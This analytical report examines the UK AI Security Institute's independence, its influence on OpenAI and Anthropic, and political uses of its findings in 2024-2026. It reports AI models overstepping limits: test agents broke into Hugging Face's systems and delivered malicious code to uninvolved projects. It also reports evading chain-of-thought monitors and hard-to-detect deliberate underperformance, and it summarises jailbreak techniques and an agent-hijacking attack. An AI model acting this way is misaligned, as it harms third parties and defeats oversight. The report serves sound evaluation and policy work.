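A tester that needs a company's permission to see its next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing that company. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes this argument about private evaluators, who may fear that they won't be invited back after a critical report. The institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't need the companies' money, but it still relies on their cooperation to see their next models.

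The institute calls itself an independent evaluator. In 2024 it wrote that outside testers often have legitimacy because they have no conflicts of interest. That year it also said it would publish only a selection of its results and would restrict proprietary information. Outsiders can't see how it applies that restriction, or whether a company has ever asked it to leave something out.

The Ada Lovelace Institute has described the AI Security Institute's work as "world-leading", as quoted in CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. But in July 2026 it called for a regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the AI Security Institute relied on voluntary cooperation and had too little connection to regulatory action.

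A House of Commons committee also warned that Britain might not be able to count even on its allies for access to advanced AI. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes the committee's report, which was published the same month.

Two months later the institute lost some of its access. On 9 September, Ruberry reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Kelly noted that this was Anthropic's second refusal in a month (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the companies restored access after 17 days.

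The institute's publications around that time are good evidence that it does not simply protect its partners. On 28 September, four days after the Politico report, it published its critical findings on GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulations. On 23 October, soon after access returned, it published its investigation of Mythos 5. The evidence would be stronger if the companies had started the dispute, because treating OpenAI more gently might not have changed the White House's position.

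Published criticism can't show what the institute chose not to publish. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 systems, but in the titles and summaries of its index it announced test results for only five named models. As of late October 2026, it had announced no results there for any named Google model, although it had extended its research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025. There may be a harmless explanation, such as different terms on publication or a focus on the models that led the cyber tests.

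The institute could make such gaps easier to judge without revealing secret tasks by listing every model it tests, with the date, the subjects covered and the reason for withholding any results.

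## What developers did with the findings

OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed faults that the institute found in their safeguards, and OpenAI has published some of the institute's less favourable results in its safety documents. It is much harder to show that a finding changed a decision to release a model. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026, but attributed the delay to its own tests and to a security incident involving its agents.

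### Private results and joint tests in 2024

When the institute published its anonymised results in May 2024, it sent each developer more detailed results. Outsiders did not know which company had made the models code-named Purple or Green, so they could not trace what the developers did with the findings.

The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed in late 2024. The institute's American partner in both tests, later renamed CAISI, had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI earlier that year. NIST, the American standards agency that houses it, announced that it would work closely with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. Both tests took place before the models were released, so the companies could in principle have acted on the results by then, but they were not obliged to.

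### The repairs of 2025

On 12 September 2025, both companies described their work with the British and American institutes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concerns its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that spot and block jailbreaks. The two institutes tested several versions, including some that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

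| Weakness that the testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| A false note that a person had already reviewed the text could get past detection entirely | Patched it |
| A universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges in encoded form | Restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack |
| Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests | Improved detection of disguised text |
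| Harmful text passed the filters in harmless-looking pieces | Made targeted changes to the filters |
| An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards |

The restructuring is probably the most valuable of these changes, because attackers can often get round a patch by varying the attack. It is also the best evidence that the findings influenced Anthropic, which wrote that the discovery had "prompted" the restructuring. But Anthropic did not separate the British findings from the American ones, so how much the institute contributed is unknown.

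OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) does describe the British work separately. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, the institute attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to three kinds of repair:

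- changes to the product, including its configuration, where harmful content could enter or leave without triggering moderation
- corrections to the way OpenAI enforced its policies
- further training of the classifiers that detect dangerous content

OpenAI also kept a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks and used it to evaluate later versions of its monitoring system. In 2026, it similarly retested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards against all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

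The same 2025 post also describes a repair that followed work by CAISI, the American institute. CAISI combined two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent with an attack that hijacked the agent, and could then take control of the computer systems the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

It is less clear how much safer the repairs made the products. According to OpenAI, the institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account. But OpenAI gave no before-and-after measurement, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mostly referred readers to the companies' own accounts. The public evidence for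 the repairs therefore comes largely from companies that benefit from appearing responsive, although both admitted to some embarrassing faults.

### How many vulnerabilities the institute found

Official sources give only vague figures for how many vulnerabilities the institute has found. Beaumont wrote in December 2025 that its work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". That is plausible, since OpenAI alone had received more than a dozen reports by September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also give the total as dozens, but say the vulnerabilities were found in tests of frontier models before release. They cite the 2025 to 2026 annual report of the department that then ran the institute. *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister (Narayan, 2026), says "a large number".

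Beaumont's list of achievements also includes the 62,000 vulnerabilities found by red-teaming agents with Gray Swan. These totals mean little without a common definition of a vulnerability, because a single report to a company may describe a whole class of attack, while a competition can count every attack that works.

The number of vulnerabilities found also does not show how many were fixed. OpenAI did not say how many reports led to each kind of repair, and a company may reasonably leave a minor fault alone. The annual report's other measures (DSIT, 2026) are the more than 30 models the institute had tested and its access agreements with the major developers. These describe the institute's work but do not show what effect it had.

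### What OpenAI printed about GPT-6 Astra

Developers issue a system card, a long safety document, with each major model. Some company documents mention the institute as little more than a credential. Anthropic, for example, lists it with CAISI and METR among the outside organisations that have tested its models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), issued at the model's launch on 3 September, is more informative because it includes a section on the institute's results and their limitations.

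The institute had tested how easily people could monitor the model. Developers look for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works less well if the model can solve problems without writing its reasoning down, or can control what it writes.

| The institute's measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on mathematics problems, without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
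| Followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning | 48% | 93% |

The time horizon rose almost ninefold, though the institute warned that the newer figure might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that GPT-6 Astra reasoned in a compressed style, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. On long simulated cyber tasks, OpenAI's system failed to supply up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it should have. This was a problem for the institute, which planned to use such summaries to monitor agents in its own tests.

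OpenAI's conclusions broadly match the institute's. The institute wrote that GPT-6 Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but said it had not tested whether the model did so. OpenAI states in the card's opening summary that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could evade monitors of its reasoning in adversarial conditions.

OpenAI had reached the same view through its own, more extensive tests, so it could have reported the problem without the institute's results. In those tests, it told the model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught GPT-6 Astra less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

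OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that the evidence of evasion came largely from tests that told the model to evade, and that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting security and safety restrictions. Monitors designed for its sabotage tests also caught almost every attempt when they could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. This argument is reasonable for sabotage, which leaves visible traces, but weaker for deliberate underperformance, which OpenAI admitted it probably could not detect reliably. OpenAI said it would not accept further deterioration beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

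Other organisations supplied the outside evidence in the card's sections on cyber capabilities and jailbreaks. Irregular tested what the model could do in a cyber-attack, and SecureBio tested the model's biological safeguards. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks and found none that were serious by OpenAI's criteria. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the safeguards would have withstood the institute's testing, which had found universal jailbreaks in every round on GPT-5.6.

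### How Zero Energy bears on the "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. A model is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of cyber-attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

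The results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, are relevant mainly to the condition about complete attacks. The agents had only a broad goal and did original research to find a route. The match is not exact because of the router fault and the missing protections, and because the definition refers to "targets", while the institute tested one network.

OpenAI first said that preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September 2026. The institute published the Zero Energy results three months later, so they could not have caused the original rating unless OpenAI had seen them privately.

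OpenAI had stronger evidence that the model met the rating's condition about unknown flaws. Its staff gave GPT-6 Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. The model took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of a browser that lacked some of the public release's protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system in under 12 hours.

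The outside evidence in the system card was more mixed. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest and failed against every fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a lower rating, but chose the higher one. Zero Energy later provided independent support for that rating, and for giving GPT-6.2 Astra the same one.

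### Whether a finding has delayed a release

In their 2025 accounts of the testing, the two companies describe fixes made before and after release, but neither mentions postponing or cancelling a launch because of the institute. This supports a narrower claim than the UK government's statement that the institute's testing "helps companies make risk‑aware deployment decisions".

OpenAI held back parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. It had also paused some training for two weeks after agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It did not restart one large training run until 28 August.

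OpenAI attributed the delay to the Hugging Face incident and its own evaluations, and did not mention the institute. GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its limits in one run of the institute's July test, which may have added to the company's concern. The delay is therefore evidence that tests can affect a release, but not that the institute's tests affected this one.

As is more usual, the institute's findings on GPT-5.6 led OpenAI to change the product but apparently not its decision to release it. OpenAI launched the model even though the institute expected to find more universal jailbreaks. If no system can withstand a determined expert, a company that waited until the institute found nothing might never release a model.

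The time available also limits what the institute can change. Its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards lasted months, long enough for several rounds of fixes. Its tests of how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra were short, and it could not finish the part that involved agents. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single test before launch. Even a short test requires access to the model. The White House's short-lived request to withhold new models put that access in doubt in September 2026.

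### Why influence is hard to prove

Showing that the institute made a difference would require knowing what a developer would have done without it. OpenAI ran three other campaigns to test the biological safeguards for its 2025 models, totalling more than 5,000 hours of work. In 2026 it used an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic pays members of the public to report faults. Any of these efforts might have found the same weaknesses.

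The companies' accounts do not include enough information to estimate how many of the institute's discoveries other testers would have made before an attacker did. If the share were 80%, then out of a dozen reported faults, only the institute would have caught two or three in time. At 20%, the number would be nine or ten.

Anthropic gave the institute's testers live scores from its classifiers, showing how close each attempt came to success, and a record of vulnerabilities it already knew about. This access makes the institute's work productive, but also makes it harder to judge how much harm the fixes prevent. Repairing a fault that an outsider would struggle to find is still worthwhile, though it may prevent less harm than the number of reports suggests.

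Several organisations can also claim credit for the same repair. NIST attributed the improvements in the two 2025 accounts to CAISI's research, done in partnership with the British institute. That is fair for joint work, but adding up the two governments' claims would count some repairs twice.

### When the company's tests point the other way

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to behave as people intend. One of its tests used some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. The researchers planted "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its task. The institute's simulations of attacks on public software projects put the same two models in the opposite order:

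| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tried to reach the planted targets | 56% | 0% |
| The institute: tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved project | 6% | 29% |

OpenAI had strengthened its alignment training after the Hugging Face incident, and the model may have learned to avoid only that kind of attack.

The institute published its results 25 days after the launch. If OpenAI had them earlier, they did not stop the release. The company had revised the system card on 9 September to explain how the honeypot test related to the model's training, and to warn that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings.

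## How ministers and Parliament used the findings

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read parts of a letter from the institute's directors to a committee of MPs and called for international rules to keep people in control of AI. The warning he read out was the directors' judgement rather than a test result, and some coverage overstated its certainty. Burnham did not announce a law to give the institute power over developers, although 12 days earlier another committee of MPs had listed the lack of such a law as a critical gap.

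### From the Seoul summit to the Trends Report

The institute published its first results in May 2024, the day before an international AI summit opened in Seoul. Ministers could cite them as evidence that simple jailbreaks worked on leading models. But because the results covered only unnamed models already in public use, ministers could not use them to criticise a particular company or to show that testing before release was working.

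A week later, MPs raised the question of testing models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release. It wanted the next government to name any company that had refused, since a refusal would have broken the agreement made at Bletchley Park. The institute had by then tested at least one model before release, so it evidently had some access, but MPs could not judge how much from its published results. The committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* still supported leaving AI to the existing regulators in each sector.

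When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he was mainly setting priorities, not responding to its findings. The May 2024 tests had covered cyber-attacks and dangerous chemistry and biology, but not fraud or child sexual abuse, which he also made priorities. The decision not to focus on bias didn't follow from the findings either, since the institute's experiment on careers advice had found a large bias.

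Ministers made more direct use of the Trends Report, which was published on 18 December 2025, according to the trade association techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In a factsheet, the UK government said it would use the report to inform policy decisions, guide its work with developers and stay ahead of fast-changing risks. These aims are so general that it would be hard to tell later whether the government had met them.

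The factsheet also promised an authoritative picture of what frontier AI systems "can and cannot currently do". The report is much better evidence of what they can do than of what they cannot, because its scores are lower limits on their abilities. It was also soon out of date, because by the following April a model had completed a simulated attack on a company network for the first time.

### Parliament's case for new rules

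Some MPs argued for regulation mostly on grounds other than the institute's tests. In a December 2025 debate on AI safety, recorded by Westminster Brief, an MP who had once worked for Ofcom, the communications regulator, compared AI with the early internet. The MP argued that Britain had held back from regulating the internet because it wanted to support innovation, and had ended up with large, consolidated companies and less safety than people might have wanted. The MP also said that existing enforcement was designed for services provided by people, whose work can be audited, and needed to change for automated tools.

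The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for immediate action in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. It found that many regulators dealt with some of the harms from AI but no single body co-ordinated their work. It was also concerned that developers could pass legal responsibility on to the organisations that use their systems, although these organisations are often less able to spot the risks.

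The institute's findings have little bearing on most of the harms in that report. The committee was concerned about systems that profile prisoners, flag workers for disciplinary action or recognise faces in public, while the institute mostly tests general-purpose language models for security risks. The committee acknowledged that the government had taken important steps on national security. Someone could therefore accept all of the institute's results and still think the government had neglected other risks.

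Later that month, Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, set out the government's position on legislation in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond, and were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government did not promise a law on frontier AI or rule one out.

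Byrne's committee held its first hearing on AI safety on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes three panels. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how the companies worked with the institute. The institute and senior officials appeared last.

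The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. It praised the institute's "invaluable work" but argued that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee early access to models or the disclosure of incidents. Nor could it guarantee that a company would act when its own safety assessment differed from a public one. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The institute's work provides evidence on at least five of them:

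| Gap | Relevant evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No legal power to obtain models | The institute lost access to some new models for 17 days in September 2026 | Whether American companies would obey a British law if their own government objected |
| No independent check on safety claims | A test by OpenAI and one by the institute ranked the same two models in opposite orders | Which test better predicts behaviour in real use |
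| No duty to report incidents | Agents in the institute's own test acted against real people | How many incidents other testers have not disclosed |
| No power to stop a release | OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 although the institute expected to find more universal jailbreaks | How strong safeguards should have to be |
| Weak protection against irreversible releases | Open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks | How much harm a delay would prevent |

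Some of the committee's wording went further than the institute's. The committee wrote that AI agents had "broken out of test environments". That doesn't describe the institute's July incident, in which the agents used internet access the institute had given them, though the committee may have meant other cases. The committee also stated as fact that frontier AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, citing answers from witnesses. Eleven days later, the institute's directors raised a similar concern as a possibility and said they were highly uncertain about it.

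The committee presented better safety rules as a way to increase growth, because businesses and the public will not adopt AI they don't trust. It used estimates by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. The committee's figure of up to £38 billion in extra output each year uses the top of that range, and the bottom would give about £12 billion (38 × 0.4 / 1.3). The estimates do not show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

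### The letter and the Liaison Committee

De Zoete and Burnikell, the institute's directors, wrote a four-page letter to Burnham dated 29 November. The next day, he read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister on his policies. The transcript is in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, which they called recursive self-improvement. In the second passage, they said they believed AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they "remain highly uncertain".

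Burnham then said that, in his view, the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". He presented the session as the start of a new conversation about AI and said he did not want to alarm anyone, because AI could bring great benefits in areas such as health research.

The letter was only one of the influences on him. He had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. On 28 November, the day before the letter's date, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He told the committee that even people in the AI companies were growing worried about the pace of progress. These conversations may have influenced him as much as the letter did, and the public can't check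 what the companies told him about their own research.

Burnham also cited a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous Friday, which had forced the department to take online services down. He said that AI tools had enabled the attack, judging by the speed and nature of the activity, though investigations were continuing. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

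November's count was therefore more than six times the monthly average for May to October. Burnham did not give the numbers, so the increase could be from five reports a month to more than 30, or from 50 to more than 300. Victims also have to recognise that an attacker used AI before they can report it, and they may have become more alert to this. The increase is still too large to dismiss, especially as the NCSC had separately described a marked rise since September. But both pieces of evidence concern people misusing AI and do not show that AI is escaping human control, which is what the directors warned about.

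### What the institute had measured

The institute also published an explanation of the subject, *Technical primer*, on 30 November. It says that AI agents in the companies already write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

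The institute calls this growing delegation "AI R&D automation" and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, with no need for human intervention. Partial automation can speed up research a great deal without leading to the full kind. Suppose that AI does a share *a* of the work *k* times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual pace, one step after another:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

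If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI did its share instantly, research could go only five times as fast, because people would still do the remaining 20% at their old speed. Full automation removes that limit, although a shortage of computing power or good ideas could still slow progress. This simple model, which is not the institute's, helps explain how the directors could report evidence of acceleration and remain highly uncertain about where it would lead. According to the primer, progress could also slow down.

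Several of the institute's findings make the warning plausible. Models could complete longer software and cyber tasks, and GPT-6 Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than its predecessor without writing down its reasoning. But these tests do not measure how fast a company's research is progressing or how much of it is done without people. The companies hold most of the evidence on that. The two passages Burnham read do not specify the evidence that AI was accelerating development.

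The directors' second passage is a forecast that compares the growth of AI capabilities with the growth of people's ability to control them. The two have no common scale. Researchers can plot the length of task that a model completes, but no similar chart shows how well people can oversee it. The directors' judgement deserves weight because they had seen far more test results than the public, including unpublished ones, but others with the same evidence could reach a different conclusion.

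The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The institute's tests support the first claim well, since by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The second claim describes a lack of evidence, which is a good reason for caution but does not show that the methods will fail.

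### How the warning became firmer

The wording changed as other people repeated or summarised the warning about self-improvement:

| Source | How it described the situation |
|---|---|
| The directors' letter | AI use is accelerating development, but how far this will go is "highly uncertain" |
| Burnham, to the committee | The prospect of recursive self-improvement has "come a lot closer" |
| Burnham, in his office's announcement | The world is "approaching a dangerous tipping point" |
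| AIAIAI.FYI, citing Reuters | The institute had a "finding" that recursive self-improvement "has sped up sharply" |

The last description comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026), a news site's summary of a Reuters story. Neither passage that Burnham read contains such a finding. The institute defines recursive self-improvement as requiring no people, and according to the primer, people still direct the research, so the process has not begun and can't have sped up.

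The site defined the term more loosely, as AI systems helping to improve themselves, which is closer to what the directors said was accelerating development. Its summary therefore has some basis, but it leaves out the directors' uncertainty. Burnham's "a lot closer" may be a fair reading of what he had heard from the institute and the companies, but it was his own conclusion. His office was more careful elsewhere in its announcement, writing that "it looks like we could be approaching" such a moment.

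Coverage of the separate warning about control was more accurate. The Straits Times, PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) and AIAIAI.FYI, in its headline, all reported that AI "could" develop faster than people can control it.

### The four principles and the plan for the G20

Burnham proposed four principles as a basis for international agreement. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript of the exchange:

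- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, perhaps based inside the companies, can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI is a force for good, and developers keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

The institute's results show how difficult some of these principles would be to meet. Under the first principle, people would have to notice when a model was misbehaving, but the institute found that GPT-6 Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. Open-weight models are a problem for the last principle, because their developers can't control who uses them.

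Byrne said that the principles echoed many of those in his committee's report. Both cover incident reporting and independent checks. But the committee also wanted to fill gaps in whistleblower protection and in the government's legal powers to obtain models and stop their release. Burnham's four principles cover none of these.

Byrne also asked whether the companies would accept the plan, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people there wanted governments to intervene. His reply did not address the redactions, which matter because an expert inside a company could learn a great deal and still be unable to tell the public.

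Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20's meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries that have already set up similar bodies, often with British help. In May 2026, The Star reported that the American government was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach.

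Drafting standards would be a more political task for the institute than testing. The institute has said that its evaluations are not pass/fail tests or a condition of release. To set a standard for a safe model, someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Byrne's committee argued that the government must make such decisions and be accountable to Parliament for them.

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres and managed IT providers under the cyber security rules, require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. The bill would not give the institute a right to test models. In its announcement,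 the government asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, but did not propose a bill on frontier AI.

The Prime Minister's Office also said that the Budget had put another £500 million towards testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. It did not say how much of this would go to the institute.

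The institute published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, the day after Burnham spoke, and the NCSC called for a response. The NCSC had helped review the design of the simulated network, so its reaction is not an independent check on the test. The results strengthen the case for better cyber defences more than the case about self-improvement, because the test measured what models can do to a network, not how companies build the next model.

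### Whether evidence or legislation should come first

Some critics think the government has relied on the institute's research as a substitute for law. The institute's loss of access to important models in September 2026 supports their view, because it had no legal way to get that access back. A voluntary system also gives a company little reason to cooperate when it expects a bad result. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for PoliticsHome, Taylor (2026) wrote that the institute kept Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress but was on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Legal powers might make the institute less dependent on companies' goodwill, but they could also make companies more guarded with the information they now share voluntarily.

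One practical reason for waiting is that the institute's estimates of time horizons and doubling times have changed quickly and depend heavily on the token budget. A law that set a fixed limit on such a measure could soon be out of date, or depend on a testing choice that few MPs would notice. Byrne's committee accepted that regulation would have to become more flexible.

Another difficulty is Britain's limited reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could require a company to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but the company might launch elsewhere first, or its own government might object. An international agreement might avoid these problems, but it would take longer and need the support of governments with very different interests.

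The case for waiting for more evidence is stronger for some laws than for others. A limit on dangerous capabilities, or a power to block a release, requires good evidence about how much danger is too much. A duty to report incidents or provide models for testing would produce some of the evidence that ministers say they need, including evidence of how much AI development is done by AI. A lack of evidence is therefore a weak reason to reject these duties, although ministers could still object that the duties would be costly or hard to enforce abroad.
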